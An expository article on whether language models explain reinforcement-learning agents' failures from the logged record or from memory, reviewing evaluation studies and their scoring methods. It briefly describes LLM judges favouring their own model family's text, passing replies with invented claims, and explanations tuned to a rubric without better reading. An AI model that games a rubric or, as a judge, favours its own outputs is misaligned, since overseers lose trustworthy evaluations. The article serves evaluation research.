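# Do language models explain reinforcement learning failures from the record or from memory?

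## What would it take for an explanation to come from the agent's record?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, usually a simulated task such as a game. The agent receives numerical rewards, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more of them. The trained agent is often a neural network whose workings nobody can read. When such an agent fails, its developers can paste a log of the failed attempt into a large language model's prompt and ask what went wrong, and the model will usually return an explanation that sounds sensible.

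A model's explanation of an agent's failure may rest on the agent's log or on the model's training text, which for a popular test environment probably includes the rules, the source code and many remarks about how agents tend to fail there. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues ask which source such explanations draw on in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a 2026 workshop paper. The question is hard to answer because a model can use both sources at once, and because a correct explanation is poor evidence that it used either one.

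### States, actions, rewards

At each step, the agent observes a state (a description of the environment at that moment) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be negative. An episode is a run from the starting state until the environment stops, and its trajectory, or record, is the logged sequence of states, actions and rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

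The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of possible actions.
- $T: S \times A \to S$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action.
- $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which attaches a number to each transition.

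"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is then a function $\pi: S \to A$. In this version, $T$ returns a single next state, so it can't represent transitions that involve chance. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses the more general form $P(s, a, s')$, the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

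A policy is trained to maximize total reward over an episode, so a good one will take a small loss now for a larger gain later. This makes failures harder to explain, because the mistake often isn't at the step that received a very low reward.

### Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake

In Lunar Lander, the agent steers a small spacecraft down to a landing pad. According to the *Lunar Lander* documentation from Gymnasium, the public library that distributes both environments, the state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. The reward goes up as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and goes down as it tilts. Firing an engine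 reduces the reward slightly. A safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100, where a crash means that the body of the craft, rather than its legs, has touched the ground.

Frozen Lake is simpler. The agent crosses a grid of ice from a start tile to a goal tile, moving left, down, right or up, and the episode ends if it steps into a hole. According to Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the agent by default earns +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The ice is also slippery by default, so the agent moves in the chosen direction or either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third.

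The slipping makes failures hard to explain. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues give an example from Frozen Lake on a 4×4 map. The agent stands on the left edge in the second row, with a hole directly to its right. It chooses "right" and lands in the hole. Under the default slipping rule, "right", "down" and "up" each carry a one-in-three chance of moving the agent into the hole, and only "left", into the wall, is safe. Going down would therefore have been just as risky, although the obvious explanation is that the agent walked into the hole and should have gone down instead. *Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026), which uses a slippery Frozen Lake to study language-model agents, notes more generally that chance can make the best decision fail or a blunder succeed.

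Both environments are used for teaching, so their rules are likely to be in any large model's training text. Lunar Lander is the first code example on the front page of Gymnasium, and its public source code, *lunar_lander.py*, repeats the description of the rewards in a comment. Dracopoulos (2025) reproduces much of the documentation nearly word for word in lecture slides. Frozen Lake has an official training tutorial (Pierré, *Frozenlake benchmark*) and is set as an assignment in a university course under the title *Gymnasium*. This evidence is circumstantial because it shows that the text is plentiful and public, but not what any particular model learned from it.

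A reader can predict an agent's typical failures from the rules of its task. Someone who has read the Lunar Lander documentation but never watched an episode can list the likely causes of a bad one, because the reward function explicitly penalises the lander for being too fast, too tilted or too far from the pad. In the source code, a comment in the hand-written demonstration controller even says that an angle of more than 0.4 radians (22 degrees) "is bad".

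### One crash, read closely

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues also print part of a prompt about a failed Lunar Lander episode. The prompt covers the last 50 steps, of which the paper shows the first and the last. Rounded, they are:

| | Step 452 | Step 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| Vertical position | 0.101 | 0.007 |
| Horizontal velocity | 0.410 | −0.242 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.042 | −0.255 |
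| Angle (radians) | 0.510 | 2.060 |
| Angular velocity | 0.804 | 1.638 |
| Leg contacts | none | none |
| Action | fire main engine | fire main engine |
| Reward | −1.68 | −100 |

Take a stock explanation first: "The lander came down too fast." It sounds right, and the craft was indeed descending at the end, having been almost level in flight at step 452. But −0.255 is a modest figure. With the conversion factor of 7.5 that Gymnasium gives for vertical velocity, it comes to about 1.9 length units per second, and at that rate the craft would need some seven seconds to fall the full height of the screen. (If the last row was logged after the impact, the collision may already have slowed the craft a little.)

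But the craft leans by 29 degrees at step 452, already more than the rule of thumb in the source code allows, and by 118 degrees at step 501. At that point it has tipped past its side and can't land on both legs, no matter how gently it descends.

The environment's scoring formula allows a rough comparison. In *lunar_lander.py*, each state loses 100 points per unit of distance from the pad, 100 per unit of speed and 100 per radian of tilt, and the reward at each step is mostly the change in this score. Between the two printed states, the distance penalty falls from 16 to 13 points and the speed penalty falls from 41 to 35, while the tilt penalty rises from 51 to 206. The units are scaled and the designer chose the weights, so this comparison doesn't prove a cause, but it suggests that "too fast" is the wrong place to start.

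The code also rules out some other stock answers. An episode ends with −100 when the body hits the ground or when the craft drifts off the side of the screen, at a horizontal position of 1 or more. The craft was at 0.126, so it had not drifted off. It had not missed the pad either, since the pad extends to 0.2 on either side of the centre.

The main engine's thrust acts along the craft's own axis, so its vertical part is proportional to the cosine of the craft's angle. At 29 degrees the cosine is 0.87, and most of the thrust pushes the craft up. At 118 degrees it is −0.47, and the engine pushes the craft down. Somebody who believed the stock explanation would probably recommend firing the main engine more, which would make things worse at that angle.

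A better explanation would therefore be roughly that the craft was already leaning and turning at step 452, the lean grew past 90 degrees, and the main engine was still firing when the body hit the ground. The two rows are 49 steps apart, or 0.98 seconds at 50 frames a second. At step 452 the craft was turning at about 2.0 radians per second, a rate that would have turned it nearly 2 radians in that time, but it turned only 1.55. So the spin must have slowed somewhere in the 48 steps that the paper leaves out, and then picked up again. Finding out whether the policy nearly recovered, and which action caused the crash, would take the missing rows or a replay of the episode with a different action. The mistake may even have come before step 452.

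### Plausible, correct, grounded, faithful

The two explanations of this crash differ in more than one way, and everyday words like "good" or "accurate" don't distinguish between them, so four properties need separate names.

An explanation is **plausible** if it convinces the reader, as "It came down too fast" does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility this way, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility doesn't depend on whether the model was correct.

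It is **correct** if the cause it states is the real cause, however the language model arrived at it.

An explanation is **grounded** in the record if the stated cause changes when the record shows a different cause. Checking this requires comparing the model's answers across several records, because a single answer can't show whether the cause would change. "It tilted too far" fits the crash above, but it is also on the list of stock causes, so the model might have given it for any crash.

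An explanation is **faithful** if it accurately reflects the reasoning process of the model being explained, again by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. In their setting, the explanation accounts for a model's own prediction, but here a language model is explaining a separate model, the policy. A faithful explanation would have to describe what inside the policy's network led it to fire the main engine at 118 degrees. The language model has seen only the network's inputs and outputs, so anything it writes about the policy's "reasons" is a guess.

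*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing faithfulness with correctness, because an explanation can give the true argument for a task without describing how the model reached its decision. Gross and Spieker, however, use "faithful" to mean true to the environment, which is much closer to "correct" in the sense used here. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense as an open validation problem, with different proxy measures giving different results.

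An explanation of a failure often doesn't need to be faithful to the policy. If the body hit the ground because the craft had rolled past its side, that explanation is true whatever happened in the network. It becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a report of the policy's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

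### Why a correct explanation need not be grounded

Suppose a language model ignores the record and gives the same answer $e$ for every crash. If $C$ is the real cause of a crash picked at random from some collection, the model is correct with probability $P(C = e)$. The best stock answer is simply the most common cause, and it scores

$$\max_{c} P(C = c).$$

Suppose excessive speed caused 80 out of 100 crashes. A model that always answers "it came down too fast", without using the record, would score 80% on correctness. A model that works out every cause from the record but misreads one record in four would score 75%, so it would rank lower.

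An episode of Frozen Lake can fail only if the agent falls into a hole or runs out of time. "The agent fell into a hole" will therefore be right for nearly every failure, and a model can say so without reading the record. Whether an explanation is correct helps show if the model read the record or relied on memory only when the real cause is unusual.

Sometimes an explanation comes from the record and is still wrong. A model may read the printed Frozen Lake map, find the hole to the right of the agent and conclude that "down" would have been safer. It has used the record, because its answer would change if the hole were elsewhere, but its conclusion is wrong if the ice is slippery.

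### Recall, applied knowledge and inference

A model can explain a failure from memory alone, by recognising Lunar Lander and naming what usually goes wrong there. It would then have written the same explanation for any other record from the same environment.

A model can also apply recalled knowledge to the record, as the close reading above did. The record does not include the facts that an angle of 2.06 radians is past the horizontal, that thrust follows the axis of the craft, or that −100 means the body touched the ground. Those came from geometry and the public source code. The conclusion still depended on the recorded numbers. With a final angle of 0.1 and a vertical velocity of −1.5, the same knowledge would have suggested that speed was the cause. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar possibility. Language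 models did comparatively well at predicting an agent's actions in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car up a hill, and the paper offers the hypothesis that common-sense knowledge of cars and hills helped.

The remaining possibility is that the model infers an explanation from the record alone, without knowing what the numbers stand for, which is the weakest basis for one. Without labels, the table above is eight unnamed columns. The third changes sign, the fourth drops, the fifth quadruples, the sixth doubles, and then −100 appears. Nothing shows that the fifth column is the one that mattered. The model would need many episodes, including successful ones, to establish that large values in that column go with crashes. The problem is clearer in Frozen Lake, where the right explanation depends on whether the ice is slippery, and two successive maps cannot show that.

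A related task, learning an environment's rules, offers some evidence on how prior knowledge and the record combine. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a task description and ten trajectories and had it write the rules as a program. Their system scored how well the program predicted the recorded observations, and the model revised it over several rounds. In a grid world with lava, agents that planned with the finished programs won 83% of episodes, compared with 8% when the model had a single attempt and no revision. So prior knowledge supplied candidate rules, and most of the success came from checking them against the record. But in a block-stacking task, the ten trajectories did not establish how the gripper behaves at the end of the row, and the programs often got it wrong.

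An explanation can therefore legitimately apply prior knowledge to the record, as an accident investigator applies aerodynamics. The important distinction is between explanations that would change if the record changed and those that would not. "Reasoning or recall" is a less useful distinction because applying knowledge involves both, and because language models learn facts and the ability to work with them from the same training text, which *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) calls knowledge-reasoning entanglement. Applied knowledge can still mislead, since the remembered rules may not be the ones in force. Lunar Lander has settings for gravity and wind, for example, and Frozen Lake's slipping can be switched off. A model that assumes the defaults may read every number correctly and still identify the wrong cause.

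Quoting the record doesn't guarantee that an explanation came from it, either. "The lander came down too fast, with a vertical velocity of −0.255 at impact" cites a real figure from step 501, but the model could have written the same sentence by deciding on the cause first and then finding a number to support it.

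## How well do language models explain trained agents, and who scores them?

Two studies, in 2024 and 2025, measured how well language models explain trained agents. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The scoring methods still matter because they have problems that a stronger model doesn't fix.

### Predicting the agent's next move

Lu and colleagues tested how well models understand an agent by having them predict it, since anyone can check a prediction against the log. Each prompt described the task and listed the agent's most recent states, actions and rewards. The model then had to answer one of four questions:

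- Which action does the agent take next?
- Which action did it take between two given states?
- How does the state change after a given action?
- What was the state before a given action?

For states made of continuous numbers, the model only had to answer whether each number went up, went down or stayed the same. The dataset had about 2,000 queries from seven tasks (the paper's table lists eight), including Lunar Lander. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

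In MountainCar, Llama3-70B predicted the agent's next action correctly 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 81% and Llama3-8B 69%. When the models had to infer the action between two states, they scored 74% to 80%. The paper's baseline is random guessing among three actions, which would score 33%. This is a weak baseline because a trained agent probably pushes the car one way for many steps before it switches, so a model that copied the previous action might also do well.

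The models did much worse on states. They got the next state right 34% to 41% of the time and the previous state 22% to 35%. This is surprising, because the MountainCar prompt includes the equations of motion, where $x$ is position, $v$ is velocity and $a$ is 0, 1 or 2 for accelerating left, not accelerating or accelerating right:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

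The next state could therefore be calculated with simple arithmetic. In one printed example, the car's position goes from −0.40838 to −0.40849 and then to −0.4104, which is what the equations give if the agent accelerates left at the last step. Llama3-8B wrote that the car was moving right and its position was increasing, apparently because it ignored the minus signs.

Scores were lower on other tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a chain of two rods, the best model predicted 65% of next actions. In Pendulum, where the model had to choose among ten ranges of force, GPT-3.5 predicted 17% and Llama3-8B under 4%. Everyday knowledge of cars and hills may have helped in MountainCar, as Lu and colleagues guess, but this comparison can't show that it did. Acrobot's state has six numbers where MountainCar's has two, and Pendulum's actions are continuous, so both tasks would be harder even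 for a model with no everyday knowledge.

The errors are better evidence of prior knowledge at work. Lu and colleagues also asked the models to judge a proposed next action in MountainCar and then read through the answers for 50 steps. One answer could contain several errors:

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Faulty logic | 5 | 19 | 4 |
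| Misread the history | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong physics | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong mathematics | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Missing information | 9 | 10 | 13 |

All three models tended to treat overshooting the goal as a risk. In MountainCar the episode ends once the car reaches the goal position, so the car can't overshoot it. Lu and colleagues attribute this mistake to a shared common-sense notion, which seems right, since drivers normally have to stop somewhere. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B also sometimes took action 0 to mean "no acceleration", although the prompt defined it as accelerating left. In both cases the models followed an ordinary association instead of what the prompt stated.

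Prior knowledge may also have helped GPT-3.5 explain the MountainCar agent. GPT-3.5 often mentioned that the car must first go left to gain momentum for the hill on the right. Llama3-70B rarely mentioned this, and Llama3-8B never did. The strategy is well known, so GPT-3.5 may have remembered it, but it may also have worked it out from the equations, and we can't tell which from its answer.

Lu and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained. A longer history improved the predictions at first, but the gains soon levelled off, and Llama3-70B's action predictions could get worse, so these models didn't make much use of a long record. Removing the task description clearly lowered most scores in MountainCar and Acrobot, although the numbers in the history stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show whether the description had helped by explaining what the numbers stood for or by prompting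 recall of a task from the models' training data.

### Explaining one action at a time

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) scored explanations directly. They trained agents on Lunar Lander and on Cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They picked 15 representative states from each environment and asked seven language models why the agent had chosen its action in each state. They averaged the scores over three runs.

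The prompt gave the models a lot of help. It named the environment and its goal and listed the effects of the actions under "Key Mechanics". Under "Common Pitfalls", it listed mistakes such as assuming that the left engine counters a positive tilt. It also included the state, the action and a list of feature attributions, which are numbers that estimate how much each part of the state influenced the policy's choice. Belouadah and colleagues computed the attributions from the policy network using Integrated Gradients.

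Human experts then gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 2:

- **Soundness** measures whether the explanation fits the environment's mechanics and the agent's goal. It is 2 for an explanation that describes the action's effect correctly and connects it to the goal, 1 for a vague or incomplete one, and 0 for one with a factual error or a contradiction of the goal.
- **Fidelity** measures whether the explanation names the features that most influenced the policy, according to the attributions. It is 2 if all the top features are there, 1 if some are missing, and 0 if none are. It is also 0 whenever Soundness is 0.

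The average Soundness scores were:

| Model | Lunar Lander, plain prompt | Lunar Lander, with search | Lunar Lander, fine-tuned | Cartpole, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 | 1.42 |
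| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.09 |

With the plain prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the two models trained to reason at length scored at or near the maximum in both environments. The other models did much worse on Lunar Lander than on Cartpole. GPT-4o's score fell from 1.78 on Cartpole to 1.05 on Lunar Lander, and its share of unsound explanations rose by 33 percentage points. Cartpole has two actions and four numbers in its state, half as many of each as Lunar Lander, so a model has fewer signs and directions to get wrong.

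The search method is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes an explanation, criticises it, rewrites it and scores the result, and the next round starts from the most promising version. Four rounds take about 16 model calls per explanation. Search raised GPT-4o's score to 1.84, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 1.00, probably because it criticises its own explanations poorly. When DeepSeek R1 did both the criticism and the scoring, Llama reached 2.00, though much of the knowledge in those explanations may have come from R1.

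The search also optimized for what the experts later measured, because its scoring step used the definitions of Soundness and Fidelity, with a bonus for fluency. The experts gave the final marks, so the gains are real by their standard. But a model can rewrite its text to fit a rubric without reading the state any better.

For fine-tuning, Belouadah and colleagues had o1-preview write explanations, checked them by hand, kept 500 per environment and used 400 of those for training. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.48 to 1.90 on Lunar Lander and to a perfect 2.00 on Cartpole. Adding search after fine-tuning lowered the small model's score again, to 1.48.

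### What a score of 2 leaves open

The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B received only the state, the action and the attributions. Its prompt didn't contain the mechanics or the pitfalls, so any facts it used about Lunar Lander's engines had to come from training. The unmodified o1-preview had these facts in its prompt. Llama scored 1.90 for soundness and o1-preview scored 2.00, so soundness evidently doesn't depend much on whether the rules come from training or from the prompt.

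A second problem is that an explainer can guess much of the explanation from the action alone. A competent lander fires its left engine mostly to correct a tilt in one particular direction, so an explainer that saw only "left engine" could guess the direction of the tilt, name the benefit and often be right. Measuring how much the state contributed would require scoring explanations written without it. If these scored nearly as high, a high Soundness score would not be evidence that a model had used the state.

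Fidelity seems better suited to the question because it compares the explanation with attributions specific to this state. But those attributions were in the prompt, so a model could score well by copying the largest ones into a sentence. The rule tying Fidelity to Soundness also makes the two scores hard to distinguish. GPT-4o, for example, got 1.05 for Soundness and 1.02 for Fidelity on Lunar Lander with the plain prompt.

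The counts for 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations make this clearer. The experts gave 38 of them a Soundness of 0, and they gave exactly 38 a Fidelity of 0. Since the first forces the second, these must be the same 38. So Fidelity never gave a 0 to an explanation that was sound but rested on entirely the wrong features, which is the failure it would most need to catch here. (It did separate some explanations with a score of 1 from those with a score of 2.)

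The study also had language models explain single actions by trained agents, with no failure to account for. Both the prompt and the rubric are written as if the action was a good one. The prompt tells the model to explain how the action helps the agent to reach the pad and land safely, and an explanation that contradicts the agent's objective scores 0. In the crash that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print, the main engine was pushing the tipped-over craft towards the ground. An explanation that stated this would be true but would score 0 under a literal reading of the rubric, while a false explanation that the engine was helping by slowing the descent would fit the prompt. Lu and colleagues' prompts make a similar assumption by describing the agent as "optimally trained" for its task.

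To explain a failure, a language model has to be free to conclude that the agent made a mistake. Neither set of scores measures how well a model does this, or whether it would reach that conclusion from the record.

### Language models as judges

Reading hundreds of explanations takes experts a long time, and many studies now have a second language model, called an LLM judge, do the scoring. Belouadah and colleagues tested whether this works. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each scored the 198 Lunar Lander explanations. The final score was the one most judges gave, or the highest if all three disagreed, so an explanation scored 0, 1 and 2 counted as fully sound.

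The judges matched the experts' exact score on 76% of explanations for Soundness and 72% for Fidelity. A judge that gave every explanation a 2 for Soundness would have done almost as well, matching the experts 75% of the time, because they gave 148 of the 198 explanations that score.

Weighted Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. In the version that Belouadah and colleagues use,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{4},$$

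$O_{ij}$ is the share of explanations that the experts scored $i$ and the judges scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the judges assigned the same mix of scores at random. Confusing a 0 with a 2 counts four times as much as being off by one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The judge that always answered "2" would also get 0. The real judges got 0.627 for Soundness and 0.611 for Fidelity, both well above chance.

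For Soundness, the paper's figures work out as follows:

| Experts' score | Judges gave 0 | Judges gave 1 | Judges gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (38 explanations) | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 (12 explanations) | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 (148 explanations) | 8 | 15 | 125 |

The judges caught 25 of the 38 unsound explanations (66%) and passed 7 as fully sound. They recognised only 1 of the 12 borderline cases. The top two rows of the table matter most for finding bad explanations, and the judges did worst on them.

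The paper's abstract reports a higher kappa, 0.77, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure probably comes from a follow-up test in which Belouadah and colleagues inserted the kinds of mistakes language models often make into correct explanations, then added these to the unsound group. That group grew from 38 to 95 explanations, and the judges caught 76 of them, or 80%. These counts give a kappa of 0.768, so 0.77 appears to be the figure for the enlarged set, and 0.63 the figure for explanations as the models wrote them.

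Belouadah and colleagues take the rise from 66% to 80% as a sign that the judges are more reliable on a balanced set, but the judges score each explanation separately, so adding more unsound ones shouldn't change how they treat the originals. If the original 38 kept their scores, the judges caught 51 of the 57 added faults (89%) but only 25 of the 38 natural ones (66%), so the added faults were easier to spot. A researcher who tests a judge on faults he planted will probably overestimate how well it does on real ones.

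The judges' errors on borderline explanations had two causes. Some judges took the wording too literally and treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". The judges also overrated explanations that were fluent but only partly correct. One clearly stated that the action reduced horizontal speed, then vaguely added that it "stabilizes rotation". The experts gave explanations like this a 1, while the judges gave them a 2. When Belouadah and colleagues used the prompt's exact terms in the misread explanations and cut the correct statements from the partly correct ones, the judges scored 85% of the borderline explanations correctly.

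This weakness would matter a great deal for failure explanations, because a judge that gives full marks for one correct, well-phrased statement would tend to reward explanations recalled from memory. A stock explanation of a Lunar Lander crash, for example, is usually fluent and partly true, since most crashing landers are descending and many are tilted.

### Whose text do judges prefer?

The three models that Belouadah and colleagues used as judges were also among the seven whose explanations were scored. The literal misreadings largely disappeared when the judge and the explainer came from the same model family. Belouadah and colleagues suggest that related models share a vocabulary. If so, a judge interprets explanations from its own family more accurately, which gives those models an advantage in the scoring.

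Showing that a judge favours its own text is hard because that text may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. To deal with this, Yang, Hu and colleagues compared only answers of about equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). They collected answers from 20 models to 100 general questions and requests. Two further models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

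Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, seeing the pair once in each order. Yang and colleagues measured a model's self-preference as how often it picked its own answer both times, minus how often it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. More capable models were not reliably fairer judges.

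So a judge may or may not favor its own explanations, and the bias has to be measured for each judge. Yang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-Chat-Latest or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they used those models' scores as the reference standard. That gap matters here because Suntharamoorthy and colleagues use GPT-5 as their judge. The reference standard is also imperfect. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, though human experts agreed with the resulting "equal" and "unequal" labels in 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The questions were everyday ones, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the results may not apply to explanations of agents.

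Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving each answer an overall score. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with a large bias.

### What judges miss in a trajectory

An LLM judge can also fail because it doesn't check the text against the log, even when it has the whole log. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, studied this with simulated customer-support agents. That setting differs from reinforcement learning, but it also involves a record of steps and a text that makes claims about them.

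The test set had 400 runs. In 100 of them the agent followed the procedure correctly, and in the other 300 Mohammadi had planted exactly one fault, such as a refund made without the required check. Every faulty run had a clean parent, the correct run from which he had made it. This allows a simple correction. Let $F$ be the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and $F_0$ the share of their clean parents that it flags. Then

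$$\Delta = F - F_0$$

measures how well the judge tells the two apart. Mohammadi calls it paired discrimination.

For four of the six types of fault, the correction eliminated the apparent skill of a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. These faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean parents just as often, so $\Delta$ was zero. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall but no ability to discriminate.

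Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same 14-billion-parameter model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs.

Yet this judge was poor at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the planted fault was an invented sentence, in one of four wordings, at the end of an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged one wording in all 8 of its runs, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though the log showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three attempts didn't help, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time.

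As with that reply, a judge may read the log carefully and still approve a failure explanation that contains an invented detail. Mohammadi's figures come from two small models and one simulated help desk, so a stronger judge may well do better. They are still a good reason to test a judge on false statements about the log before relying on that judge.

By the same standard, Belouadah and colleagues' judges did fairly well on explanations with planted faults. They gave a 0 to about 89% of these and to only 8 of the 148 sound explanations (5%), so they could tell good from bad. But they had trouble with the faults that models produce on their own.

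### Checking one claim at a time

A stricter method is to split an explanation into separate claims and check each one against the log, instead of scoring the explanation as a whole. Each claim is marked as supported, contradicted or undecided.

Take an invented but typical explanation of the Lunar Lander crash that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print: "The lander drifted away from the pad and came down too fast. The agent failed to fire the main engine, so the craft tipped over and crashed." Checked against the two printed steps, it comes apart quickly:

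| Claim | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lander drifted away from the pad | Horizontal position 0.128, then 0.126, with the pad extending to 0.2 | Contradicted |
| It was descending at the end | Vertical velocity −0.255 | Supported |
| The descent was too fast | A speed, but no safe limit | Undecided |
| The agent failed to fire the main engine | Main engine firing at both steps | Contradicted for these steps |
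| The craft tipped over | Angle 2.060 radians, or 118 degrees | Supported |
| The missing thrust made it tip over | Nothing that could show this | Undecided |

Only two of the explanation's six claims are true, and one of the false ones would send a developer looking for a fault in the wrong place. A lenient judge who scored the explanation as a whole might still give it full marks, because it is fluent and mentions the tilt.

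Different claims need different checks. A short program can look up a value or compare two steps more reliably than a language model that overlooks minus signs. Claims about mechanics, such as which way an engine pushes, need the environment's rules or source code. Claims about causes need an experiment, such as a replay with a different action, because the log of one episode can't settle them. A checker that has only the log should leave them undecided and not count the true claims around them as evidence.

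A language model is still useful for splitting the text into claims and turning each one into something a program can test. It can make mistakes at that stage, but a person can inspect the list of claims much faster than a long argument for a score of 1 or 2. *Trajectory-judge* and the self-preference study both give some support for this approach. In *Trajectory-judge*, a judge that checked every step still missed invented statements in the reply, and in the self-preference study, narrower questions reduced bias. Neither tested claim-by-claim checking of failure explanations, so how well it would work there is unknown.

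Scorers need to check whether an explanation leaves out something important, as well as what share of its claims are supported. For example, "The lander was descending and then hit the ground" is fully supported but nearly useless. Belouadah and colleagues' experts took omissions into account when they marked down vague answers.

Mohammadi's correction suggests a way to deal with claims that are true of almost any failure. Suppose there are $n$ failed episodes, and let $s(e_i, \tau_j)$ be the share of claims in explanation $e_i$ that the log $\tau_j$ supports. One can compare each explanation's score on its own log with its average score on the others:

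$$D_i = s(e_i, \tau_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(e_i, \tau_j)$$

A stock explanation would no longer score well just because it is usually true. Nearly every crash would support "The lander was descending", so its $D_i$ would be close to zero. Only a few would support "The craft had tilted past 90 degrees while the main engine was firing", so that explanation would score much higher on its own log than on most others.

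If the model chose a cause from memory and supported it with figures from the log, that cause could still pass every check and get a high $D_i$. Detecting this requires changing what the model sees and comparing its answers.

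## What happened when the name of the environment was hidden?

To test whether language models explain failures from memory, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues had three models explain the same Lunar Lander crashes twice, first from a prompt that named the environment and then from one that didn't. A model that relies on its memory of Lunar Lander should do worse without the name. GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations did become less correct, but DeepSeek-R1's became more correct, and both changes have several possible causes.

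The study is a short paper from TRUST-AI, a workshop on trustworthy AI held in Bremen in August 2026. According to the *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026* (2026), three reviewers assessed each paper and the suggested limit was nine pages. That limit may be why the paper leaves out some important details.

### 91 failures, 678 explanations

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate how much reward will follow each action. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues ran trained policies repeatedly and collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander. They kept only failures with different final states, to avoid duplicates.

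Llama 3.2 (Meta, September 2024, 11 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025, 671 billion) and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025, size unknown) each explained the 91 failures once from a short prompt and once from a long one, which makes 91 × 3 × 2 = 546 explanations. All three models then explained the 44 Lunar Lander failures again from an obfuscated prompt, which adds 132. The totals imply that each model answered each prompt only once per failure, so the study can't show how much a model's explanations vary when the prompt is repeated.

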